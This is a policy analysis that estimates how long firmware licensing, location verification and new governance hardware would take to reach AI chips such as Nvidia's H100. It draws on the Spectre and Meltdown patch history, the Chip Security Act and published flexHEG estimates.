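The design needs a chip with three features. Secure boot checks the firmware's signature before the chip starts. Rollback protection prevents a return to older firmware. The third feature is memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's product description for the H100, a widely used AI chip, lists the first two. Petrie infers that it has the third, because the chip has to store the oldest permitted version number somewhere.

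Public documents don't show how much of this memory is free, and Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits are. If each licence permanently uses one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years with weekly licences. Licences of about 18 days would make them last about five years, but chips could then keep running for up to 18 days after a regulator stopped issuing licences. Restarts would use up the bits faster, because a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to request fresh approval each time it starts. This needs no permanent record, but the regulator has to answer every request.

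The H100 therefore probably has a usable control, but only Nvidia can confirm it.

Fewer companies would also have to test and pass on an update than in 2018, when each computer maker prepared its own BIOS. Nvidia sells most of the AI accelerators in data centres and signs their firmware, and according to Petrie, large companies own most AI chips. Other chipmakers would still need their own versions if the rule covered them. Unlike the Spectre repairs, licensing requires continuing approval, so a regulator must be ready to approve licences before the firmware goes into use. Otherwise, lawful data centres would stop working.

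Petrie estimated that a prototype would take three months and a more robust version six, and that new and existing chips could have the feature within a year. He had no access to the chips' internal designs and called the estimate rough. He thought the feature would probably be simpler to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the chip would not need to detect the type of workload.

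The 2024 paper also acknowledged that someone with physical access to the chip might defeat the firmware, though perhaps only with expensive equipment and not easily on thousands of chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, still considered firmware the fastest route but took this weakness more seriously, because firmware relies on a few existing security parts and a sophisticated attacker might need to overcome only one of them. He instead proposed new circuits to protect 10,000 or more chips against a secret project with a billion dollars to spend. By his account, firmware licensing could make stolen or smuggled chips harder to use but could not be relied on against an owner with that much money.

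### Location checks on chips already in use

Nvidia has already released software that estimates where its chips are. Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reported in December 2025 that the company had demonstrated it privately in recent months. The software estimates location from the delay in messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within about 1,000 kilometres. An Nvidia official said the software would be about as precise as other internet-based location services, and Republic World's sources said it could indicate which country a chip is in.

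Nvidia released the service to all its data-centre customers on 11 May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence (Nvidia, 2026). Operators mainly use it to monitor temperature, power use and faults. They install an open-source program on each server, and the program sends the readings to Nvidia's cloud.

Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation, which a government would need to check a firmware update. According to Nvidia, the program on the server collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, and the chip signs them. A separate Nvidia service compares them with reference values that the company produced when it built the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the operator asks for it.

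The attestation works on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was looking at options for older chips, but the May release offered only monitoring for Hopper. A government might therefore be able to enforce Petrie's licences on an H100 without being able to use this service to confirm that the firmware was running. Petrie also wanted the signed report to include the oldest firmware version that the chip will accept, so that the regulator knows the owner cannot install anything older. If the current reports leave this out, Nvidia would have to add it.

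Location reports also cannot show whether a chip in a permitted country is doing work for a customer in a prohibited one. The US Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. The software also cannot switch a chip off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to reduce smuggling much while operators could decline to install it.

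Nvidia began to remove that choice on 30 November 2026, when it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, would have to use Fleet Intelligence. They must be able to show the identity and location of their chips to auditors from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. TecnoAndroid (2026) noted that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain how auditors would verify locations. Nvidia also did not specify penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

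Nvidia released the software generally about five months after announcing it, and took almost a year from that announcement to announce a broad requirement to use it. By then the service covered more than 100,000 chips, a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands that Nvidia said in May it was running in its own cloud.

### What the vendor will agree to

In 2018 the chipmakers wanted the repairs as much as their customers did. Nvidia's attitude to governance features depends on what the features do. In August 2025, some policymakers wanted exported chips to have a remote off-switch. Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), and argued that hackers could exploit such features. When Nvidia announced its monitoring software four months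 later, it stressed that customers could choose whether to install the software and that the software could not change how a chip works.

Nvidia has been less clear about whether compulsory tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements in a proposed law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the proposal, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed his account, which first appeared in MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing and has an interest in the law passing, and Nvidia did not comment. However, Nvidia had by then spent six months offering software that estimates a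 chip's location, so his account is plausible where customers cooperate.

The November requirement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate about export controls, so political pressure probably influenced the timing. Such pressure might not be enough to make Nvidia accept licensing, which can stop a customer's chip and is therefore much closer to the off-switch the company rejected.

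Petrie suggested that, in return, chipmakers be allowed to sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. An early draft of the proposed law, published by the House Rules Committee, likewise said that security mechanisms could allow larger and faster shipments abroad. The government has already made a similar bargain. In November 2025 it approved the export of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". That deal was worth a great deal to Nvidia, and the reporting requirements were a small burden. A licence that could stop the chips would be harder to sell to customers, so the same bargain might not work.

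### Owners who gain nothing from the update

The biggest difference from 2018 is that a Spectre patch protected the person who installed it, while licensing firmware limits what owners can do with an expensive machine and lets somebody else decide whether it keeps running. Even organisations with good reason to install security patches took six weeks on average, according to the Ponemon survey. Planners cannot assume that owners will install a restriction on themselves as quickly.

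Supporters of firmware licensing can reply that a government or vendor could give owners the motive they lack to update. Petrie suggested requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of keeping a warranty or of favourable treatment when applying to buy more chips. Nvidia already uses access to chips in this way. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that cloud companies in the region had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, a status that gives them preferred access to new chips.

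These incentives should work on companies that expect to keep buying from Nvidia, including the large cloud operators, whose cooperation would cover much of the installed base. They are much weaker for someone who obtained chips illegally, since that owner probably has no valid warranty and cannot openly order more. The Senate Banking Committee cites Justice Department cases alleging schemes to divert $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips and $510 million worth of servers.

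Threatening to withhold later updates would also put little pressure on owners. The chip keeps working on its old firmware, and an owner may rather risk an unrepaired flaw than accept a new restriction. Because unwilling owners hold the hardware, no one else can install the update.

The leverage is therefore weakest over the owners a government most wants to reach. Wide use among lawful owners would still help, because inspectors could focus on chips that had stopped reporting. A missing report would not prove smuggling, since the machine might be broken or disconnected.

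#### What the Chip Security Act would add

Foster and the bill's other sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would require about $12 million of government spending through 2031, so the public cost is unlikely to be an obstacle.

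By early December 2026 the Act was close to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the Act had changed little.

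The Chip Security Act would give Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the March text with the original and found that this deadline had grown from 180 days. Commerce would have two years, up from one, to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them. If the Act becomes law in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not be required until December 2030, and Commerce could decide not to require them. Rehman has no legal training, but quotes the deadlines directly. A version the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June for the defence bill has the same one-year limit for the first requirement.

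Even so, the Act might not lead anyone to install new firmware. It defines a mechanism to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and periodic on-site inspections would count. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that the committee's version does not require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, and that Commerce can waive some rules if they would harm American competitiveness.

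The requirement also applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. On a plain reading, it doesn't cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner. The Act therefore motivates companies that are buying chips, but gives very little motive to those that already have the chips they need.

### Withdrawing a faulty release

Fleet Intelligence would be easy to withdraw. It runs on the server and only reads data from the chip, and the operator can remove it if it causes trouble.

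Licensing firmware is harder to withdraw because rollback protection stops owners from returning to an earlier version. In 2018, owners could return to an old BIOS or turn the faulty mitigation off, but under a licensing scheme either option would let them escape the licence. The vendor therefore has to fix a fault by issuing a newer version, and some chips may be unusable in the meantime. Intel took 52 days after its recall to finish replacement microcode for its products of the previous five years. An AI company could lose a great deal of money if its chips were idle for that long.

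Operators could reduce this risk by installing the firmware on a small share of their machines first. They would raise the oldest permitted version only after the new one had run without trouble for several weeks. Until then they could still go back to the old version, so this suits owners whom the regulator trusts. Petrie also warned that an insecure version would remain usable on any chip whose owner had not updated past it, and therefore wanted thorough tests before every release. The vendor has less room than Intel had to release early and correct mistakes later.

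### Whether rivals could prepare in secret

In 2017, chipmakers could prepare their fixes in secret because customers did not need to inspect them. Intel encrypted its microcode, and owners who already relied on its processors had little reason to suspect that a security update would harm them.

Rival governments that agreed to limit AI development, by contrast, would each need to know that the feature worked on the other side's chips and did nothing else on their own chips. A feature that appeared without warning would look like a backdoor. American calls for location checks have already prompted China's cybersecurity regulator to summon Nvidia and ask whether its chips contain backdoors.

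Attestation only partly solves this, because it can show that a chip runs the firmware Nvidia approved, but a foreign government would still have to find out what that firmware does. Nvidia has published the code for the program that runs on the server so that others can audit it. Rivals would probably also want to examine the chip's firmware and confirm that the signed version came from the code they had read. Nobody did anything comparable in 2018, so the Spectre record is no basis for estimating how long it would take.

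They would also have to agree on who signs the licences. Petrie suggested requiring several regulators to sign each one, for example two out of three, mainly to limit the damage if someone stole a key. If two rivals both had to sign, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing, but if one signature were enough, each could approve its own chips and the licence would restrain neither. A third signatory could break the tie, but both sides would have to trust it.

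A chipmaker could still begin developing licensing firmware in private. Nvidia showed its location software to selected people for months before the public learned of it. If Petrie is right, this could save up to six months of development, but the inspection would still have to follow.

### A schedule for a cooperative owner

No published schedule for a governance feature appears to be based on the response to Spectre and Meltdown, so the dates below are inferred from that response and from Petrie's estimates. They assume that a government and a chipmaker agree on 1 January 2027 to add licensing to one family of chips already in use, that the law already allows it, and that the chips have the necessary memory, secure boot and rollback protection.

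| Date | Step | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | The chipmaker has a prototype | Three months, from Petrie |
| 1 July 2027 | A robust version is ready for trials | Six months in all, from Petrie |
| 10 September 2027 | The chipmaker releases it to all operators | 71 days of trials, the gap between Intel's first microcode and its completed coverage of recent products |
| 22 October 2027 | The average operator has installed it | Six weeks, from the Ponemon survey |
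| 19 November 2027 | Operators block older versions, and attestation confirms this | Four weeks of running without trouble, with no source behind the figure |

The whole process takes 322 days, or about ten and a half months, close to the earlier estimate of 329 days for Intel's microcode. The totals are close partly because both include the survey figure and the 71 days, so neither confirms the other. The rest of the new total is Petrie's six months of development and the four weeks of running without trouble, while the earlier estimate instead includes the seven months that the chipmakers took to produce their first release.

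The largest operators could probably install the firmware in less than six weeks, since Google had updated its cloud before the public heard of Spectre. The regulator could cause a longer delay, because its system for approving licences has to be ready by 10 September, when operators can start installing the firmware. The last step also assumes that the chips are Blackwell or newer. For Hopper chips, Nvidia would first have to extend its attestation service, or inspectors would have to visit.

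Location reporting could start much sooner because the software already exists. A cooperative owner who decided on 1 January 2027 to adopt it and took the average six weeks would have it running by 12 February.

### A schedule for an unwilling owner

For an owner who does not want the feature, the date depends on how they get the chip and what they still need from others. The next table uses the same starting date and firmware, which was released on 10 September 2027.

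| Situation | Feature in place | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The owner buys a new chip | 10 December 2027 | The chipmaker loads the firmware and blocks older versions at the factory; delivery takes three months, with no source behind the figure |
| The owner has the chip but needs more chips or support, and a law passes on 1 January 2027 | 12 February 2028 | The law covers chips already sold and takes effect after one year, like the first stage of the Chip Security Act; installation takes six weeks |
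| The same owner, but Congress has to start on a new law | 1 September 2029 | Congress needs 567 days, the time from the Chip Security Act's introduction to the agreement of 3 December 2026; the law then takes effect as in the row above |
| The owner has the chip and needs nothing from the vendor or the government | No date | The owner has the hardware and no reason to install the update |

The third row comes 32 months after the start, almost two years after the firmware is ready. The figure for Congress is in one sense a minimum, because the Chip Security Act had still not passed after 567 days, but Congress might act much faster in an emergency. A chipmaker could also change its terms of sale without a law, as Nvidia did in November, but that would affect only customers who still wanted something from it.

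The first row is the most promising because the owner never has to agree to an update. Even there, the date is only when the feature arrives on the chip, and the feature may still be unable to resist an owner with the money and skill for the physical attacks Petrie described. Petrie expected a more robust version, built into new chips, to take two to four years.

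## Scheduling a governance feature that needs new hardware

Petrie estimates that a version built into new chips would take two to four years. Other published estimates for governance hardware range from one year to eight. Much of the spread arises because some estimates end when a design works, and others only when new chips have replaced most of the old ones.

### What the published estimates count

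*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, gives the longest estimate. It allows 18 months to 4 years for research and development, then 4 years for "sufficiently widespread deployment", for a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

Ansari credits both figures to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working if the firmware was out of date or a required licence had expired. Current AI chips already have some of the parts. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to supply the rest, of which protection against tampering is the hardest.

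CNAS's summary of the findings gives no figure for deployment, and "sufficiently widespread" could mean half of all chips or nearly all of them, so the four-year figure is the weaker part of the estimate. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog post on these mechanisms, calls the CNAS forecast the best expert forecast its author found, but notes that it omits costs.

In *Part II*, the technical report in a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) made a separate, rough estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading AI chip designs. Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, but a footnote cites unnamed sources who say that a major change to a chip's architecture takes three years from design to rollout. To the one to four years, Petrie and Aarne added 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being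 useful for developing the most advanced AI, based on work by the research institute Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts active work.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic. They allow two to five years for new chips with stronger security to be developed and to saturate the world's stock. They allow one to three years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers.

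| Estimate | Development | Deployment | Total | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari, from CNAS | 1.5 to 4 years | 4 years | 5.5 to 8 years | Leading chip firms do the work |
| Petrie and Aarne | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Computing capacity keeps growing as it has |
| Scher and Thiergart, new chips | Not separate | Not separate | 2 to 5 years | Governments strongly support the work |
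| Scher and Thiergart, added hardware | Not separate | Not separate | 1 to 3 years | Governments strongly support the work |
| Processors with Spectre or Meltdown fixes | Nearly 15 to 25 months | Not counted | Not counted | The companies already wanted the fix |

These estimates are less independent than they look. Aarne worked on both the CNAS report and *Part II*, and Scher and Thiergart cite earlier work by the same small group. No chipmaker appears to have published its own estimate.

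The processor dates end when the first repaired chips went on sale, so they are comparable only to the development column. The low end of development time for governance hardware, a year to 18 months, is close to the nearly 15 months for Intel's first laptop chip with a Meltdown fix. The high end, four years, is almost twice the 25 months that AMD took. A planner therefore has to decide whether a feature resembles the Meltdown fix or something much larger.

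### Why a large block takes longer

The Meltdown fix probably changed what the processor did after one failed permission check. A flexHEG effectively adds a second computer. Its Guarantee Processor watches what the AI chip does and checks it against agreed rules, and its Secure Enclosure protects both the Guarantee Processor and the AI chip from the owner.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on what a country is promising. If the country wants to prove what its chips did in the past, the enclosure only has to show evidence of tampering. If it wants to commit to rules on how the chips will be used, the enclosure must detect an attack and permanently disable the chip before the attacker gets around those rules.

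Petrie and Aarne considered putting the Guarantee Processor on the circuit board or inside the main chip. Putting it inside the chip would make the signals much harder for an attacker to alter. Smugglers also could not divert chips before the factory added the processor, because the same masks would print it and the main chip.

#### Many small blocks instead of one large one

Petrie's embedded off-switch looks like a smaller change. It would place thousands of security blocks across the chip, each with its own allowance that licences top up, as in his firmware design. Each licence is valid only for a random number that the block has just generated, so the owner cannot reuse an old one. The block checks the licence's signature against a public key wired into its circuit. When its allowance runs out, the block stops doing one small but essential job, such as addition or routing data.

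To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. The attacker could not copy a secret from one chip to unlock others, because the main design stores only the public key. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Modern chips already contain many ready-made blocks from other companies, so Petrie regards adding more as standard procedure.

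But the transistor count understates the work. Engineers would have to choose thousands of operations for the blocks to control, deliver licences to every block, and confirm that no useful calculation can avoid the blocks. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors leaves little room once each block has defences against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage.

Reliability is also a problem. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alerts could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If a cluster had 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, and each of those 100 million blocks had a one-in-a-billion chance of wrongly stopping on a given day, the cluster would suffer a stoppage about every ten days. The chipmaker would need long tests to show that the true rate was lower.

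#### How far the next chip has got

*Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of AI chips, puts the typical time from register-transfer level (a detailed description of the circuit in code) to bring-up (the first testing of finished chips) at about 18 months. That excludes deciding what a feature should do beforehand and moving to mass production afterward. If those stages take another 18 months, the total matches the three years that Petrie and Aarne's unnamed sources gave for a major change.

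A small fix can enter this process late. Intel held the Cascade Lake design back for about two weeks to add one. A large hardware block affects the chip's layout, power supply and timing, so engineers need it near the start. If it isn't ready, the chipmaker must either delay a product worth billions of dollars or leave the feature for the next one. With a new design every year, a feature that misses one by a month could have to wait another eleven months.

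A chipmaker can shorten manufacturing somewhat, though not design, by confining a late change to a few masks, paying the factory to fast-track the first wafers, or putting the order ahead of its other products.

#### Convincing a rival

A rival government would want to inspect a new circuit as closely as it would inspect licensing firmware, which adds work that Intel's fixes never needed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside AI chips. It also lists technical work still to be done, including developing a way to scan a chip's layout and check that it matches the published design.

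Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a sample of the finished chips. Inspectors could do the audit while engineers were still working, but the imaging would have to wait until the factory had made some chips. If inspectors then found a fault in the circuit, the chipmaker would need new masks and another round of manufacture.

Building the feature more deeply into a chip makes it harder for the owner to remove, but also harder for an outsider to check. Petrie and Aarne would put it in separate blocks with a public design, so that inspectors don't need to see the rest of the chip. Scher and Thiergart see little precedent for a fast processor that two rivals both trust, but they note that a separate governance processor can be much slower than the AI chip it monitors, which makes a trusted one easier to build.

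Two allies, or a government dealing with its own companies, could skip much of this. The four-year estimates apply better to a feature that has to withstand a hostile state than to one that helps a regulator check honest firms.

### Hardware added to existing servers

Spectre and Meltdown leaked data inside the processor core, where no attached device could intervene, so owners had to choose between a software fix and a new chip. Governance features have a third option, an attached device, because much of what an AI chip does is visible from outside it. For example, training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly and draws a great deal of power.

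Petrie and Aarne describe several places for an added Guarantee Processor:

- **A spare slot in the server.** Each tray of Nvidia's NVL72 racks has eight slots for drives, and operators may not need all of them. Nvidia already lets other companies' devices read the AI chip's memory directly, but not when the chip's confidential-computing mode is on. A skilled owner might also feed the device false data.
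- **The network card.** A modified card would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the cluster, so it could check or block the data passing through. The rules would then hold even if nobody trusted the AI chip itself. Companies other than the chipmaker might be able to build it.
- **The management controller.** This small computer already supervises the server's hardware, and a governance version could replace it.

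Baker and colleagues discuss two related devices. Network taps would intercept data between chips and check it against the work the owner had declared. Analog sensors would measure quantities such as power use, so that inspectors could estimate how much computing the chips had done. Both could be added to existing chips, although the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip and so would save less time.

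A simpler addition limits how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. The group could still run a finished model for users, since the slow link could carry the text of questions and answers, but it could not exchange the far larger updates needed to train a model together with chips outside the group. They think this would need only small changes to existing technology, plus inspectors with access to the building.

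#### How long the additions would take

Scher and Thiergart expected that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. That target now looks out of reach, since in April 2026 Ansari still classed flexHEG as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

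Installation takes time as well. At eight chips per server, 4 million chips would fill 500,000 servers. If 200 teams each fitted ten servers a day, the work would take 250 working days, or about a year. The number of teams is a guess, but finishing within months would require a very large workforce. Each server would also be out of use while a team worked on it.

Added hardware is easier to remove than hardware inside the chip, and more people handle it before it reaches the server. A sealed enclosure would help, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that it can interfere with cooling because AI chips produce so much heat. The owner also has to let the installers in, so added hardware is useful for governments that have agreed to inspect each other's declared data centres, but not for chips whose location nobody knows.

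Its large advantage over new silicon is that it could cover chips already in use, including those in countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest products.

### How quickly new chips take over

A feature that exists only in new chips protects nothing when it is first introduced. After that, the share of the world's computing capacity that has the feature depends mainly on how fast that capacity grows.

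If capacity on that day is K and grows by a factor of g every year, the total after t years is K × g<sup>t</sup>. If owners retire nothing, the old chips still provide K, which is a share of g<sup>−t</sup>. The share with the feature is therefore 1 − g<sup>−t</sup>.

If capacity starts at K and triples each year, it reaches 3K after one year, with new chips providing 67% of the total. After two years it reaches 9K, with new chips providing 89%. The table also covers slower and faster growth, and a fleet of constant size whose owners replace a fifth of it each year.

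| Years since the feature appeared in all new chips | Capacity doubles yearly | Capacity triples yearly | Capacity quadruples yearly | No growth, replaced over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 75% | 20% |
| 2 | 75% | 89% | 94% | 40% |
| 3 | 88% | 96% | 98% | 60% |
| 4 | 94% | 99% | Over 99% | 80% |
| 5 | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 100% |

The growth rate in the formula should be that of all installed AI chips, not that of the computing used to train frontier systems. According to Ansari, the latter has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year, but the total number of chips can grow more slowly because companies can devote a growing share of their chips to a single system.

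Ansari's estimate allows four years for deployment. By then, these results suggest, new chips would provide 99% of total capacity if capacity were tripling and 80% if it were not growing. Four years is therefore a cautious allowance in a boom and a reasonable one in a stable market. It would be too long for a government that needed only two-thirds of capacity to have the feature.

Growth could slow before the feature is ready, and the old chips would then keep a substantial share for longer. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the present trend can continue past 2030, because AI chips would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

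The formula also holds only if every manufacturer includes the feature from the same day. If makers outside the agreement supply a fifth of new capacity, the share can never exceed 80% while the old chips remain, and after two years of annual tripling it would be 71%. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips today, so a few governments could require the feature in nearly all of those chips. China is investing heavily to end its dependence on these companies, which Ansari sees as setting the main deadline. He argues that governments may keep this control for about as long as developing and deploying the hardware would take. Estimates of China's progress differ widely, and one that Ansari cites puts self-sufficiency years or even decades away.

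### What the old chips can still do

The old chips' falling share of capacity makes the situation look safer than it is, because all of those chips remain. When new chips provide 89% of capacity, the old ones can still perform as many calculations as they could on the first day.

Whether this matters depends on which danger a government is worried about. If it worries about whoever has the most powerful AI system, share is a sensible measure, because the leaders will need the newest and largest clusters. Petrie and Aarne had this danger in mind when they counted the years until old chips were no longer useful at the frontier.

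If the concern is that somebody will train a system above a fixed level of danger, the risk depends on the number of old chips, and better training methods make each chip more useful. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three every year. A model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. At that rate, a fixed stock of old chips could support about nine times as many training runs at a given level of ability after two years.

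Scattering the chips across many sites might not prevent a state from training a large model. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could eventually use 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each instead of one with 100,000. They judge that even a 30% increase in cost would be well within such a state's budget. Distributed training has mostly worked only at smaller scales so far, but an agreement that ignored small sites would be relying on it to fail at larger ones.

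Old chips may also stay in use longer than a five-year replacement cycle suggests. CNAS (2026) reports that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more than it did several years ago, even though better chips are now available. Owners have little reason to scrap a machine that customers still pay well to use.

#### The cost of replacing them early

A government could pay owners to hand over their old chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Both figures are round assumptions, and the total excludes new servers, installation and downtime. The cost could also be lower, because newer chips do the same work for less money.

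Delay would make replacement much more expensive. If those 4 million chips were the whole stock and computing capacity tripled in a year, the stock would equal 12 million H100s. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year, so replacing that capacity would cost about $277 billion. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* also warns that existing chips become a harder problem as factories produce more of them.

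Manufacturing capacity might be a tighter limit than money. According to CNAS, company leaders consistently identify the production of AI chips as the bottleneck in expanding their computing. With computing capacity tripling each year, factories would need about seven and a half months to produce as much as the existing stock. If all of that output went to replacement, nobody's computing capacity would grow during those months. Companies in a race would strongly resist this, though a government that wanted to slow AI development might welcome it.

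Added hardware would be far cheaper. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers would find a 5% increase in cost a significant burden if regulations required the hardware. That is $1,500 on a $30,000 chip, or $6 billion for 4 million chips. These figures are a limit on what owners would tolerate, and nobody yet knows whether a device with a tamper-proof enclosure could stay within it.

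Tracking the old chips costs even less. Inspectors can count them, install cameras and check that none leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart propose starting this early and encouraging universities and small companies to move their chips into large data centres, so there are fewer places to inspect. Tracking would tell a government how much unprotected capacity exists and where, but not what the chips are computing.

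### Two worked schedules

The next table combines development and replacement times, assuming that the chipmakers cooperate. Like the firmware schedules, it starts on 1 January 2027.

The small circuit change takes 22 months, as long as Intel took to put its first server chips with built-in fixes on general sale. It might be a counter that the owner cannot reset, added to the chip's existing security module. The estimate is valid only if a suitable design has not yet gone to manufacture. The large new block takes four years. Three are for the major redesign, and one is for agreeing on the design with a rival and examining it, though that one-year figure has no source. Four years is also the upper end of the development estimates from CNAS and from Petrie and Aarne.

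| Milestone | Small circuit change | Large new block |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| All new chips have the feature | 1 November 2028 | 1 January 2031 |
| 67% of capacity, if it triples yearly | 1 November 2029 | 1 January 2032 |
| 89% of capacity, if it triples yearly | 1 November 2030 | 1 January 2033 |
| Every chip, if the fleet is steady and owners replace it over five years | 1 November 2033 | 1 January 2036 |

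The small change reaches 89% after 46 months, and the large block does so after six years. The first result is near the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's range of 3.7 to 7.9 years, and the second is in the upper half. The first column is generous in one respect, since Intel took 22 months to bring the fix to one family of chips and kept selling older designs. A government would have to make every chipmaker switch on the same day.

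The dates in the two columns are only 26 months apart, but the stock of chips without the feature grows quickly in that time. If capacity triples every year from January 2027, that stock will have grown to about 7.5 times its original size by November 2028, the date for the small change, and to 81 times by January 2031, the date for the large block. The large block would therefore leave almost eleven times as much unprotected capacity as the small change. If capacity only doubled each year, the stock would grow to 3.6 and 16 times its original size, which is still more than a fourfold difference. For anyone concerned about the absolute amount of unprotected computing, a modest feature in the next chip may be worth more than a strong one two years later.

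However, a modest feature might not stop the owners who matter. If a well-funded state can bypass a counter, putting it in more chips does little to protect against that state. A government could avoid choosing between the small change and the large block by asking for the small change first and the large block when it is ready. CNAS recommended stages of this kind, starting with licences in firmware, then chips that reveal tampering, and finally chips that resist it.

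Added hardware could cover some of the gap. If its design and testing took two years from January 2027 and installation took one more, cooperative owners would have it on their existing chips by 1 January 2030, a year before the large block would appear in any new chip. Manufacturers could also fit it to new servers from January 2029, which would stop the number of unprotected chips from growing while engineers finished the block.

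The law may set a later date than the engineering does. Under the Chip Security Act's revised deadlines, Commerce might not require stronger mechanisms until December 2030. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives anti-tamper features and ways to slow a chip down as examples of such mechanisms. By then, a small change begun in January 2027 would have been on sale for two years, and the large block, begun at the same time, would be almost ready. But a chipmaker that waited for the final rule before starting would not have the large block in its products until the end of 2034.

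Governments can bring that date forward by paying for the design before they decide to use it. CNAS notes that a feature can stay unused in the chip until it is needed, and suggests rewarding companies that build one early with better access to export markets. Buyers might still object to a dormant off-switch, as Nvidia did when American policymakers asked for one. A dormant meter or a stronger security module would be easier to accept, and later firmware could use it.
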